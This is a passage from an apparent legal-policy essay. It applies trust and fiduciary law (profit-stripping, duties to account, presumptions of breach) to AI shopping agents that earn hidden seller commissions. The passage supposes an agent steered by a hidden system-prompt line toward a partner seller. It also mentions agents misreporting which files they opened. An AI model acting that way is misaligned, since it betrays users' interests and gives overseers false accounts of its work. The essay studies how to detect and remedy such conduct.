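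A provider's failure to explain a choice is stronger evidence of disloyalty when other evidence already points that way. If the system prompt told the agent to favour the partner, perhaps half of the choices were disloyal, and a failure to explain then implies disloyalty with probability 0.67 even when f is 0.5. This is a good reason to require some proof from the user first. The inference weakens if disloyal providers can invent explanations. If half of them convinced the court, the 0.69 would fall to 0.53. An agent's own statement of its reasons should therefore count for little, given how often agents misreport even which files they opened.

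So far providers have either been able to explain their conduct or not, but a provider that has evidence may also choose to withhold it. A court that is suspicious of such silence can do surprisingly well. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate 1981 articles, mainly using sellers who know the quality of their products.

Suppose that agents have overcharged users by between $0 and $40, with every amount equally common, and that each provider has a log showing its own figure. A court that knows only this would assume that a silent provider overcharged by the average, $20. Every provider with a lower figure then does better by producing its log. The remaining silent providers average $30, so those below $30 produce their logs too. This continues until only providers that overcharged by the full $40 have nothing to gain by producing theirs. The court can then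 treat silence as an admission of a $40 overcharge, without ordering anyone to disclose.

The argument needs evidence that the court can verify. Otherwise a provider that overcharged by $40 would submit a log showing no overcharge. The court also has to know that the provider has the log. If half of the providers have no log and the court cannot tell which, only those that overcharged by less than about $23 disclose. Those that overcharged by more stay silent, and the court treats every silent provider as having overcharged by about $23. The provider in the $450 purchase, which overcharged by $25, would narrowly prefer to stay silent. Producing the log must also cost little, or silence may only mean that disclosure was expensive.

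English judges worried about these conditions long before economists wrote them down. *Lord Eldon Redux* (Licht, 2017) describes early nineteenth-century cases in which Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, ruled on trustees who bought trust property for themselves. Eldon assumed that such a trustee had learned everything a trustee could learn, which amounts to presuming that the trustee holds the evidence. Trust law's presumptions against a fiduciary with missing records have a similar effect. But Eldon did not think any court could safely establish what a trustee knew or whether the trustee had passed it on, which is the kind of information economists call non-verifiable. He therefore relied on a strict rule against the purchases instead of drawing inferences in each case.

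A court could verify which offers an AI agent's search tool returned if someone other than the provider kept a copy. The agent's reason for choosing one is much harder to verify, and the provider may not know it either. An adverse inference could push a provider to reveal the $425 offer without settling whether the agent passed it over because of the commission.

### Profit-stripping without a "what if"

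English law avoids some of this difficulty by basing liability on the fiduciary's profit instead of the fiduciary's reasons. The leading recent authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). A fiduciary must hand over any profit made from the position unless the beneficiary has given fully informed consent to the fiduciary keeping it. This applies even if the beneficiary lost nothing and the fiduciary was honest. According to the majority, the profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary receives it.

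The rule can be hard on honest people. In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), a House of Lords case usually known as Boardman v Phipps, the fiduciary, Boardman, was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 shares in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned that the company was badly run and that its shares were worth more than they seemed. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more. Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought almost all the rest themselves, took control and sold off parts of the business, which made money for every shareholder, including the trust.

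Another beneficiary sued for a share of the two men's profit and won, by three votes to two in the House of Lords. The men had used information and an opportunity that came to them as the trust's agents, without the trustees' informed consent. They were liable even though the trust could not have bought the shares, but the courts let them deduct their expenses and a "liberal" allowance for their skill and work.

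The defendants in Rukhadze had behaved much worse. They worked for a business that was helping the family of a dead Georgian billionaire find and recover his assets, and they decided to take the work for themselves. Before they left in 2011, they disparaged their employer to the family. They later signed their own contract with the family and made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% of it for their work and skill and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million, plus interest.

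On appeal, they mainly argued that they would have made the money anyway. They said the family would still have hired them if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal. They asked for a "but-for" test, under which a fiduciary gives up only the profits it would not have made without the breach. All seven judges dismissed the appeal, and the majority refused to consider such hypotheticals. In the majority's view, a court should look at what happened and ask whether the profit owed its existence to a significant extent to something the fiduciary had because of the position, such as property, information or an opportunity.

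The majority's reasoning was partly about evidence. The fiduciary usually knows more than the beneficiary about what would have happened without the breach, and few beneficiaries would risk expensive litigation if the answer could reduce their recovery to nothing. In the terms used above, a "would have profited anyway" defence lowers r, and it also lowers q by discouraging claims. Refusing the defence has some of the same effect as shifting the burden of proof, since the fiduciary cannot win on this point whatever evidence it produces.

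Some judges disagree. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), the Cambridge Law Journal's note on the case, explains that Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred a but-for test. The defendants would have lost under that test as well. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the breach must have caused the profits, but the majority in Rukhadze thought that court's reasoning was mistaken.

The majority's claims about deterrence are less convincing for hidden breaches. Lord Briggs, who wrote the main judgment, argued that the rule deters best when a tempted fiduciary knows that losing all the profit is "a virtual certainty". In Rukhadze it nearly was, because the defendants left to serve the same client and their former employer was almost sure to notice. But for a secret $20 commission with q at 0.05, even a rule under which every claim succeeds takes back an average of $1 per purchase.

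The allowance for effort lowers the sanction further. In Rukhadze it was worth about $45 million. A fiduciary who expects to keep a quarter of the profit may find a breach attractive even when discovery is certain, unless that quarter only covers the value of the work. Lord Briggs thought it useful that nobody can count on receiving the allowance. *Accounting for Profits* finds this unconvincing and criticises the judgments for giving very little guidance for later cases. Lord Burrows would not ordinarily grant an allowance for a deliberate or cynical breach, and a provider that wrote a preference for its partner into the system prompt would struggle to argue that its breach was neither.

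Critics say the rule overdeters. The defendants called it draconian and unjust to honest fiduciaries who put their own time and money at risk. In a 1968 article, the legal scholar Gareth Jones attacked the Boardman decision and argued that a fiduciary should not have to give up a profit that was not made at the beneficiary's expense. The criticism has some merit, because a solicitor who has read about Boardman might well leave the shares alone, and the trust would then miss its own gain. Lord Briggs answered that a fiduciary can always ask for consent, or resign and wait long enough not to be using anything gained from the position. That is a fair answer when the beneficiary is easy to reach and able to judge the proposal, but it works less well when trustees are cautious or the opportunity will not last.

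### Commissions and data

If a court treated the provider of a shopping agent as a fiduciary and applied the English rule, the user in the $450 purchase would only have to show that the provider received $20 from the purchase and that the user had not given informed consent. The user would not have to prove why the agent chose that seller. The provider would owe the $20 even if the agent was right to reject the cheaper offer because of its three-week delivery time. The user could claim the $25 loss instead, but would then have to prove it.

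This would also make some technical evidence irrelevant. A provider might run the same agent on the same task with the commission removed (a counterfactual re-run) and show that it still picks the $450 offer. Under Rukhadze, that amounts to arguing that the provider would have made the money anyway. In Singapore, or under Lord Leggatt's approach, the result could matter a great deal.

The rule's breadth is a drawback here too, because it reaches commissions that did not influence the agent, including one from a seller that also had the lowest price. A provider could avoid liability by crediting commissions to users, but a provider that uses commissions to fund a free agent might start charging for the service instead. The AI AGENT Act draft is more lenient towards affiliate commissions, so under it, it again matters why the agent chose as it did.

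The provider's other way to avoid liability is to get the user's consent, but that consent must be "fully informed", which is a demanding standard. The bookshop experiment would give a court reason to doubt that a "Sponsored" label was enough. A label also would not show the user how much the provider was earning or what other offers there were.

A court can easily strip commissions that a seller pays per sale, but many deals do not work that way. If a seller pays $1 million a year for preferred treatment and the agent sends it 50,000 orders, the payment averages $20 an order, though the agent would have sent some of those orders without any deal. A court that refuses to consider hypotheticals does not need to identify those orders. This makes the calculation easier, but the court also takes some money for orders the deal did not produce. A seller could also pay with cheap access to its product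 data or favourable terms on another contract, which leaves no sum to divide.

Gains from users' data are harder still. To buy the item, the agent needs the user's address and spending limit of $500. The provider could use this information to target advertising or train its next model. English law can treat such information as the beneficiary's property. At an early stage of the Boardman litigation, Lord Denning said that an agent who collects information for a principal and then profits from it must account for that profit. The trial judge had been more cautious, holding that not everything a fiduciary learns on the job counts as the beneficiary's property. A user's budget and address, which the provider has only because the user needed something bought, seem a much stronger case for that treatment than general experience of how people shop.

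A court that established the duty would still have to value the gain. One user's sessions make no measurable difference to a model trained on millions of them, so a court that looked at each user separately might find no profit. If it looked at all users together, it would find a profit that also depended heavily on the provider's engineers, computers and other data. It would then have to rely on an allowance for those contributions, a method that even its supporters call uncertain. If the provider has improved its model but not yet earned anything from the improvement, there may be no receipts to account for.

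A court could award the licence fee the provider would have had to pay to use the data. That fee doesn't measure the provider's gain, and if it is the full penalty, the provider can take the data first and pay later. Regulators have sometimes removed the gain without putting a price on it. In 2021, the FTC's settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. A company that has spent heavily on a model could lose far more from such an order than it gained from the data. The order also still depends on someone finding out what the company trained the model on.

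## The duty to keep records and render an account

The duty to account is unusual because a beneficiary can demand an account without alleging that anything went wrong. Most legal claims begin with a suspicion, which the user in the $450 purchase does not have. When a beneficiary demands an account, the fiduciary must produce the evidence the beneficiary needs to judge its conduct.

### From the demand to the release

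The beneficiary first asks the trustee for an account, usually by letter. If the trustee does not answer properly, the beneficiary can ask a court to order one. In *Trustee's duty to account*, the barrister Simon Hill (2026) reviews the English cases, under which the beneficiary has to show only that the trustee failed to account.

The trustee must say what the trust's assets were, what happened to them, what they are now and what the beneficiaries have received. The detail required depends on the trust. In one 2020 case, a five-page letter with extracts from a company's accounts was enough, but courts expect clear and detailed records from paid trustees. A judge said in 1819 that a person who owes an account must be "constantly ready" with it, so waiting for the accountants to finish is no excuse.

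In a full account, the trustee lists every receipt and payment with its date, its amount and the document that supports it. The beneficiary can then challenge the account in two ways. Falsifying an entry means striking out a payment the trustee had no authority to make. Surcharging the account means adding something the trustee received but left out, or should have received but did not.

Suppose a trustee starts the year with $10,000 in cash and a flat. The account shows that the trustee spent $6,000 on bonds, $2,500 on the beneficiary's school fees and $1,500 on "advice" from a firm that the trustee's brother owns. It also shows that the trustee let the flat to a friend for $700 a month, when other tenants would have paid $1,000.

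If the trust deed did not allow the payment to the brother's firm, the beneficiary can falsify that entry. The court then treats the $1,500 as if it had never left the trust, and the trustee has to replace it. The beneficiary can also try to surcharge the account with the missing rent of $300 a month, or $3,600 for the year. If both challenges succeed, the trustee owes the trust $5,100.

The beneficiary can make these choices with hindsight. Sheehan (2019) explains in *Equitable Remedies for Breach of Trust* that a beneficiary who discovers a forbidden investment that did well can adopt it. If the trustee had put the $1,500 into forbidden shares now worth $4,000, the beneficiary would leave the entry alone and the trust would keep the shares. If the shares had fallen to $500, the beneficiary would strike out the purchase, and the trustee would owe $1,500 less whatever the shares sold for.

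The missing rent is harder to recover than the $1,500. An ordinary account, which English lawyers call an account in common form, covers only what the trustee received. The beneficiary can use it to add a dividend that the trustee left out, but not rent that nobody collected. To recover the rent, the beneficiary must allege a specific breach and ask for an account on the basis of "wilful default", which requires only carelessness despite its name. American courts use "surcharge" more loosely, for almost any sum they make a trustee pay.

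After ruling on the challenges, the court orders the trustee to pay whatever is due and approves the account. A beneficiary can also accept an account privately and sign a release. Either way, the trustee is protected from later claims only over facts the account disclosed. CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a chapter of an American law textbook, gives the example of a trustee who reports having reduced the insurance on a house because its value was falling. If the beneficiary does not object and the court approves the account, a later claim over the missing insurance may well fail.

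In the $450 purchase, the user would find it hard to falsify the payment because they had authorised anything under $500. They would have to prove that the agent chose the seller for the provider's benefit, and would then recover only $25 after giving credit for an item worth $425. The $20 commission should be easier to recover because the provider received it. On the English view that a fiduciary's secret profit belongs to the beneficiary from the start, the provider would have to enter the commission even in an ordinary account.

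### Thirty years late

The English case of Henchley v Thompson shows how the procedure works when a trustee has kept almost no records. David Thompson was a trustee of his wife's family's trust from 1972 until it ended in 1993. In 2016, some beneficiaries asked the High Court to order an account. Thompson, who was about 80, had not kept copies of the accounts and argued that an order would be pointless.

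The court made the order anyway in 2017. The judge thought Thompson had put more effort into fighting the claim than into looking for papers. Thompson had to list every asset the trust had acquired, with its price and seller, and all the trust's income, payments, loans and distributions. Where he could not give a figure, he had to describe what he knew and what he had done to find out.

An accountant then rebuilt the trust's history from thousands of pages of tax calculations, bank statements and cheque stubs. The account had 1,202 entries and took more than 1,000 hours to prepare, according to Deputy Master Linwood's final judgment in *Claire Henchley & Ors v Patricia Thompson CBE & Anor* (2024). The beneficiaries valued five of their complaints at more than £7.6 million, without evidence for the figures. Most of their objections did not identify an entry in the account. Some amounted to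 saying that the trustees should have invested better, an objection that an account in common form does not allow. Others concerned deals inside companies whose shares the trust had owned, but the 2017 order did not cover those deals.

Linwood rejected every objection and approved the account in March 2024, more than three years after Thompson died. The beneficiaries had obtained a great deal of information but no money. Excluding the companies' own deals could also matter for AI agents. If the seller in the $450 purchase paid its commission to the provider's parent company, an account of the agent's dealings alone might not include the commission.

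### Missing records

Thompson's accountant could find copies of the records that other people had kept. When nobody has copies, a trustee might expect to benefit from the missing records, so courts resolve doubts about what they would have shown against the trustee.

Violet McCabe inherited about $330,000 from her husband in 1929 and received $50,000 in trust for their daughter, Virginia, until Virginia turned 21. She mixed the two sums and kept no records. When she filed an account in 1947, she claimed to have spent $54,065.34 on her daughter, including $22,500 for board, clothes and laundry at a flat $125 a month. A California appeal court rejected that item as guesswork. McCabe returned with a month-by-month breakdown that came to $23,739.45, which she had worked out by talking to her maid and to people who kept similar homes.

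The trial court accepted the new figures, but Presiding Justice Barnard (1950), in *Estate of McCabe*, reversed the decision. Trustees must prove every item with satisfactory evidence, and any doubt that comes from their own failure to keep records counts against them. McCabe had presumably fed and clothed her daughter, but she could not show what it cost, and the court also doubted that she had meant at the time to charge the trust for it.

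The trustee in Wisconsin's *Richards v. Barry* (1968) was a banker who kept no accounts of some of the trust's activities for long periods. The trial court allowed $7,463.11 in poorly documented farm payments because the trustee had acted in good faith and the farm had not lost money. Chief Justice Hallows found neither reason sufficient, because every trustee should act in good faith and a successful trust needs complete accounts as much as a failing one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disallowed the payments and denied the trustee his fee of $5,560.85.

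The disallowed payments and the fee came to $13,023.96. But the court would not make the trustee pay the beneficiaries' lawyers and accountants, and their bills of $12,197.35 came out of the trust, so the trust gained only about $800 on these items.

The rule also applies to large institutions. In 2017, the estate of Elizabeth de Sanchez wanted JPMorgan Chase to account for a trust she had set up for herself in 1927. Nobody could find the trust deed, but the bank's papers showed that the trust had existed in 1940. JPMorgan argued that she must have revoked it, and that the bank would never have destroyed the records without first accounting to her. In *Matter of Sanchez*, the New York court that handles estates called the argument about the records "specious" (Anderson, 2017). If the bank had obtained a release, it had every reason to keep it. Accepting the argument would let fiduciaries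 avoid questions by throwing records away. The court gave JPMorgan 45 days to account.

A trustee who keeps poor records can face consequences beyond the disputed sum. A practitioner's note, *When the centerpiece of a trustee's defense … is an empty file cabinet*, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the standard American summary of trust law, under which a court may remove the trustee, cut the trustee's pay or charge the trustee for proceedings that good records would have made unnecessary.

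The rule makes sense even if missing records are weak evidence of wrongdoing. The calculations in the previous section used a fixed value for f, the chance that a loyal provider cannot explain a purchase. But a provider that will lose money whenever it cannot produce a log has a reason to store logs properly, which lowers f.

It is less clear what the user of a shopping agent would recover under the rule. McCabe and the Wisconsin banker each claimed credit for a definite sum, so the court could simply refuse the credit. In the $450 purchase, the payment is fully documented but the other offers are not, and a court that presumed a better offer would have to decide how much better. It could use the lowest price that an independent price-tracking service recorded for the item that day. If no such price was recorded, the commission is the only definite figure available.

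### Time limits and settled accounts

The solicitor Kevin Modiri explains in *Duty To Account* that most English practitioners had assumed a beneficiary had six years to seek an account. In the 2017 Henchley decision, the court rejected that view for accounts in common form because they do not depend on any breach. Claims that arise out of the account can still be too late, and a court may consider the delay when deciding whether to order an account at all. A trustee's duty to account does not automatically end on retirement.

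English judges rarely refuse to order an account, but they can. In Henchley, the court declined to order one for a second family trust because Thompson had no realistic prospect of discovering what had happened to its investments. Courts are less willing to order an account in business disputes, and are unlikely to do so if it will not lead to a payment. Hill contrasts this with an ordinary family trust, where the information is valuable in itself. A provider facing a demand over $25 would probably argue that its relationship with the user is a business one.

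New York recognises a narrow exception for accounts that nobody can now reconstruct. In Matter of Reckford (1954), the trustee was a father and the only beneficiary was the son who worked with him. After both had died, someone with a claim on the son's estate wanted an account, and the court required that person to offer some evidence that the father had never accounted to the son. Anderson refused to extend the exception to JPMorgan, a professional trustee that had been in place throughout and had no family relationship with Sanchez.

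The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, gives trustees more certainty. A beneficiary generally has one year to sue after receiving a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and states the time limit. Without such a report, the limit is five years from the end of the trust, the beneficiary's interest or the trustee's service, whichever comes first. A provider could benefit greatly from a similar rule, because a user who never read the report would still lose the claim after a year. But a receipt for $450 would not start the one-year period, because the report must contain enough information to reveal the problem.

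### Agreements that exclude the duty

Providers write their own terms, so they would soon exclude a duty to keep records and render an account if the law let them. Trust law has faced this problem because people who set up trusts sometimes try to excuse trustees from accounting.

Berdena Raak was a widow in her late seventies whose husband had always managed their money. After he died, her children took control of about $104,600 of her assets and became trustees under a written agreement. One paragraph of the agreement said they "need keep no accounts" while she was alive and not disabled, because she kept control. When a bank took over her affairs, the children returned only about $32,600.

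In Raak v. Raak, which CALI reprints, a bank asked for an account, and the children relied on a clause in the trust. A Michigan appeal court decided that such a clause can excuse trustees from keeping formal accounts but not from accounting to a court. A beneficiary who cannot find out what happened to the property has no practical way to enforce the trustee's other duties. English courts reason in much the same way, and the 2017 Henchley judgment placed the duty to account among the "irreducible minimum obligations" of a trustee.

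The Uniform Trust Code requires trustees to report at least once a year to the beneficiaries who are currently entitled to payments, and to any other beneficiary who asks. The report lists the trust's property, debts, receipts and payments, and the source and amount of the trustee's own pay. A beneficiary can waive the reports and later withdraw the waiver. An optional provision prevents the trust deed from removing the duty to answer certain beneficiaries' requests for information, but many states have weakened it or left it out.

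An account on demand mainly helps people who already have a reason to ask for it. An annual report has the advantage of also reaching people who suspect nothing, so it can raise the previous section's q, the chance that someone brings a claim.

Human agents owe a weaker duty under section 8.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. They must keep and render accounts of money or other property that they receive or pay out for the principal, and must not mix the principal's property with anyone else's. But the duty is "subject to any agreement with the principal", so a provider could try to exclude it in its terms of service. It also covers only money and property, so an agent who turned down a $425 offer would have no payment to record, and the principal would have to rely on the separate duty to disclose important facts.

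### The logs that AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, though this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and deployer monitor how it operates.

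The article lists the events to be logged only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, a field where mistakes can lead to an arrest. Logs of those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. That is fairly close to an itemised account.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but six months is far shorter than the decades for which trustees may have to account. A user who learned of a secret commission a year later might find that the provider had lawfully deleted the evidence.

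None of these three articles gives the user access to the logs. Under Article 21, providers must give a public authority access if it makes a reasoned request. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions that deployers base on high-risk systems, but not to a record they can check. The EU's data protection law could sometimes fill the gap, because a person can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. That would include a user's instructions and purchases but not the provider's contract with a seller.

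In any case, a shopping agent is very unlikely to be high-risk. The Act's list covers uses such as hiring, marking exams, assessing credit and controlling borders. Choosing a $450 item for a consumer is not on the list, so the provider would not have to keep these logs.

The draft of the AI AGENT Act covers shopping and gives users access to the records, but it sets no retention period. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced requires records that are both real-time and auditable. An auditor could then test whether the purchase took place as recorded. But the draft's records clause and its instruction on standards for auditable records mention only actions taken, so the auditor still might not see the rejected offer.

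The ban on waivers in the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner is in line with trust law, but the exception for records the user has deleted weakens the ban. Someone who clears an agent's history to keep a birthday present secret could also erase the only evidence of a hidden commission. The draft does not require the provider to warn the user about this.

### An account for the $450 purchase

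To get a useful account from a shopping agent's provider, a court could adapt the detailed order in Henchley. A log of actions does not contain most of the entries the account would need.

| Entry | In the $450 purchase | Would a log of actions show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions received | Buy the item for less than $500 | Sometimes |
| Payments made | $450 to the partner seller, with a receipt | Yes |
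| Offers seen | $450 and $425, with each seller's delivery time | No |
| Offers rejected | The $425 offer, with any reason recorded at the time | No |
| Payments from sellers | $20 to the provider for this order | No |
| Model version | The exact model and settings on that day | Rarely |
| Hidden instructions in force | A line in the system prompt that favours partner sellers | No |

The offers should come directly from the search tool's results, because an agent's own summary could include comparisons it never made. Even those results may be incomplete. If the search tool had removed the $425 offer before the agent saw it, the account would show only one offer and the purchase would look sensible. The provider would therefore have to list the sellers it searched and any rule it used to filter or rank them.

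Payments from sellers are the most useful addition to the record for ordinary users, who can recognize the conflict of interest without any technical knowledge. An issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues that both developers and deployers of agents should be fiduciaries, with a duty to act free of undisclosed conflicts. Recording each payment would put that duty into practice. If a seller pays a yearly fee instead of a commission, the provider could describe the arrangement and give the total.

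The entry for hidden instructions could reveal why an agent acted, which English trustees generally do not have to explain when they account. However, as Hill notes, a trustee cannot withhold a document that the beneficiary is otherwise entitled to see just because it reveals the trustee's reasons. The system prompt could be such a document, in which case the provider would have to hand over some of the best evidence of why the agent chose the partner, even though it had no duty to explain the choice.

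The model version matters less to the user than to an expert who wants to repeat the purchase without the commission. If the provider has retired the model or failed to store part of the session, the provider should say what is missing and how it tried to recover it, as Thompson had to. The account is useful only if the log behind it is genuine and complete, which requires separate technical proof.

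Few users would read all this for a single purchase, and the bookshop experiment suggests that even a short disclosure may not affect them much. But software can read accounts in a standard electronic format. A consumer organisation could collect them from thousands of willing users and check how often agents chose a partner over a cheaper identical offer.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The cost of storage is the weakest objection to keeping records. If a shopping session produces four megabytes of text, storing it for six years at a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month costs about two-thirds of a cent. Storing ten million sessions would cost roughly $66,000. Screenshots could raise that tenfold or more, though a provider could keep the text of each offer instead.

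Disputes over accounts cost far more than storing the records, as the legal bills in *Richards v. Barry* show. No court could sensibly spend days on one user's $25. The provider would have to generate accounts automatically, and someone other than the individual user would usually have to pursue a pattern of bad entries. Good records made at the time at least avoid the kind of reconstruction that took more than 1,000 hours in *Henchley*.

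Privacy is a more serious concern. The record of a complete session can contain the user's address, budget and health problems, and sometimes messages from other people. The longer a provider keeps such records, the more data a thief can steal and the more the provider may be tempted to use for other purposes. A short retention period would reduce these risks, but it would also help a disloyal provider by deleting evidence of its conduct sooner.

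Part of the conflict disappears if providers store personal and shared records separately. The system prompt, the model version and the contract with the seller are usually the same for many users and need not contain personal data. A provider could keep those for years after deleting the session, so the user's right to delete a conversation is not a good reason to delete the instruction that favoured a partner. The provider could also send each user a copy of their own account and then delete its version, although many users would lose theirs.

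Trade secrets are harder to dismiss as an objection. A system prompt may take months to write, and commission rates are valuable to competitors. Publishing the rules an agent uses to choose products would also help sellers manipulate it. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but an account goes to the beneficiary and includes only what that person needs. In a 2016 English case, the court gave charities that were due to inherit a trust's capital information about that capital, but not about the income, which belonged to someone else. A provider could similarly tell the user the commission on their order and the instructions that affected the choice of seller, and leave out the rest.

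The user would still have to trust the provider to choose the right extracts. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in February 2025, after a mobile phone company turned away a customer because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrets under the EU's data protection law must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The same arrangement would suit a system prompt, because a judge or regulator could read all of it and check that the provider's extracts included the line about partner sellers.

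## Presumptions of breach in conflicted transactions

A full account of the $450 purchase would show that the seller paid the provider $20, but not that the payment influenced the agent. Judges have often faced cases in which the beneficiary could prove a conflict of interest and little else. They responded by presuming a breach once the beneficiary proves the conflict. The strictest rule does not let the fiduciary defend the deal by showing that it was fair, but milder rules let the fiduciary win by proving that the terms were fair or that the beneficiary freely agreed to them.

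### When fairness is no defence

Trustees who buy trust property for themselves, or sell their own property to the trust, are self-dealing. The beneficiary only has to show that the trustee did this without permission. The beneficiary can then undo the transaction or let it stand, whichever is better for the trust, and can claim the trustee's profit. American courts call this the "no further inquiry" rule because they do not examine the price or the trustee's motives. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike down such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

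The rule can produce odd results. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) imagines a trustee who must sell a trust's Monet to pay taxes. The trustee sends it to Sotheby's and makes the highest bid, so the trust receives more than anyone else would have paid. If the trustee resells the painting at a profit a few years later, the beneficiary can still claim the profit. If the trustee keeps it, the beneficiary can have the sale reversed. A trustee who knows this will not bid, and the trust will get a lower price.

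Trustees can avoid the rule if the trust deed authorises the deal, the beneficiary consents or a court approves it. *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 802* includes authorisation and court approval among its exceptions. Illinois's *760 ILCS 3/802* also requires the trustee to hand over any profit from a transaction that the beneficiary undoes.

The Uniform Trust Code makes the presumption of breach absolute only for deals on the trustee's own account. When a trustee deals with a spouse, a sibling, the trustee's own lawyer or a company in which the trustee has an interest, the court still presumes that the conflict affected the deal, but the trustee may prove otherwise. The official comment, quoted in *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie 2005), treats a fair price and ordinary commercial terms as evidence for the trustee. Leslie opposes making the presumption rebuttable because it lets professional trustees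 profit from many deals that courts used to forbid.

### Proving fairness or free consent

When a trustee buys a beneficiary's share of a trust instead of the trust's property, English courts apply a milder "fair-dealing" rule because the beneficiary takes part in the sale and can refuse it. Once the beneficiary shows that the buyer was the trustee, the trustee must prove that the price was fair, that they told the beneficiary everything relevant and that they did not exploit their position. The American rule Langbein cites is similar, but its disclosure duty also covers facts the trustee should have known but did not.

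The law of undue influence also protects people whose adviser was not a trustee. The leading English case, Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) (House of Lords, 2001), concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. A claimant must show that they placed trust and confidence in the other person and that the transaction calls for an explanation. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, the court presumes the influence, but the claimant must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation.

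The other person must then produce evidence that the claimant acted freely. Independent legal advice usually helps, but Lord Nicholls warned that someone can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under another person's influence. He also thought it would be absurd to presume wrongdoing whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present or a patient agrees to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

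Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a comparable rule for company insiders. If a controlling shareholder or most of the board stands to gain from a deal, another shareholder can ask the court to apply the "entire fairness" test. The insiders must then prove that they negotiated fairly and that the price was fair. Approval by independent directors or by the other shareholders could move the burden of proof back to the claimant. A controlling shareholder generally needed both approvals to avoid the test, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 in a case about the dating company Match Group.

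Delaware's legislature relaxed this in March 2025 with a statute, SB 21. A controlling shareholder now needs only one of the two approvals for most deals, though a buyout of all the other shareholders still needs both. The statute also makes it harder to challenge the independence of directors who meet a stock exchange's standards, and it generally does not treat anyone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder.

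In Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group, a shareholder argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally limited the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery and wrongly applied to deals made before it became law. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in early 2026. Insiders can therefore avoid having to prove fairness by obtaining one valid approval.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | What the fiduciary can prove in reply |
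|---|---|---|
| No further inquiry | The trustee dealt with the trust on their own account | Only authorisation, consent or court approval |
| Uniform Trust Code, deals with associates | The trustee dealt with a relative or connected business | The conflict did not affect the deal |
| Fair dealing | The trustee bought the beneficiary's own interest | Full disclosure, a fair price and no abuse of position |
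| Undue influence | A relationship of trust, and a deal that calls for an explanation | The claimant acted freely |
| Entire fairness | A controlling shareholder or most of the board had a conflict | A fair process and price, or an approval that SB 21 recognises |

### Cunningham v. Cornell

When the burden of proof shifts can matter as much as the burden itself. An American claimant normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before obtaining the defendant's documents through discovery. A presumption would be of little use if the claimant had to disprove the defendant's excuses at that stage, before seeing any records.

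The US Supreme Court considered this problem under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace pensions. ERISA forbids the people who run a pension plan from obtaining services for it from a "party in interest", a term that includes companies already serving the plan. On its own, this rule would ban most ordinary service contracts. A separate section exempts reasonable contracts for necessary services at reasonable prices, along with many other transactions.

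Cornell University hired two companies to keep records for its employees' retirement plans and paid them fees based on the plans' assets. Employees sued in 2017. According to Groom Law Group, the lower courts disagreed about what the employees had to allege. The trial court required evidence of self-dealing or other disloyalty. The appeal court considered this too strict, but it required the employees to allege that the exemption for necessary services did not apply.

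The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the employees on 17 April 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Cunningham v. Cornell University*). A claimant need only allege the elements of the prohibited transaction, and the people who run the plan must plead and prove an exemption. Justice Sotomayor wrote that one section of ERISA contains 21 exemptions, with more in regulations, and saw no good reason to make claimants rule out some but not others. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Supreme Court Lowers the Bar for Pleading ERISA Prohibited-Transaction Claims* (2025) notes that employees may now be able to sue without alleging that anyone acted disloyally.

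Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, agreed with the result but worried about the consequences. Pension plans cannot operate without outside services, so a lawyer could file a claim over almost any plan. Discovery is expensive, and a defendant might pay to settle a meritless case to avoid it. The whole Court expressed "serious concern" that claimants would get past the motion to dismiss too easily (quoted in Jones Day, 2025).

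The Court suggested five safeguards. Under Rule 7 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order the claimant to reply in detail to the exemption the defendant relies on, and dismiss the case if the claimant has no plausible reply. The judge can also dismiss claims by people who suffered no injury, limit early discovery to the disputed exemption, penalise lawyers who file baseless claims, and order one side to pay the other's legal costs. Alito thought it remained to be seen whether these measures would be enough.

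A similar rule would help the user in the $450 purchase mainly by giving them access to evidence. Once the user alleged that the agent bought from a seller that paid the agent's provider, the provider would have to justify the purchase. The judge could first order the provider to produce the offers its search tool returned for that one order, which should cost little if the provider kept them. A user whose agent had already found the lowest price might lose at once for lack of injury, but could still claim the commission under the English profit rule.

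The ruling covers only ERISA's list of prohibited transactions, so it does not help a claimant who cannot identify a conflicted transaction. Groom Law Group points out that it leaves in place the tougher standard for general claims of breach of fiduciary duty.

### Langbein and Leslie

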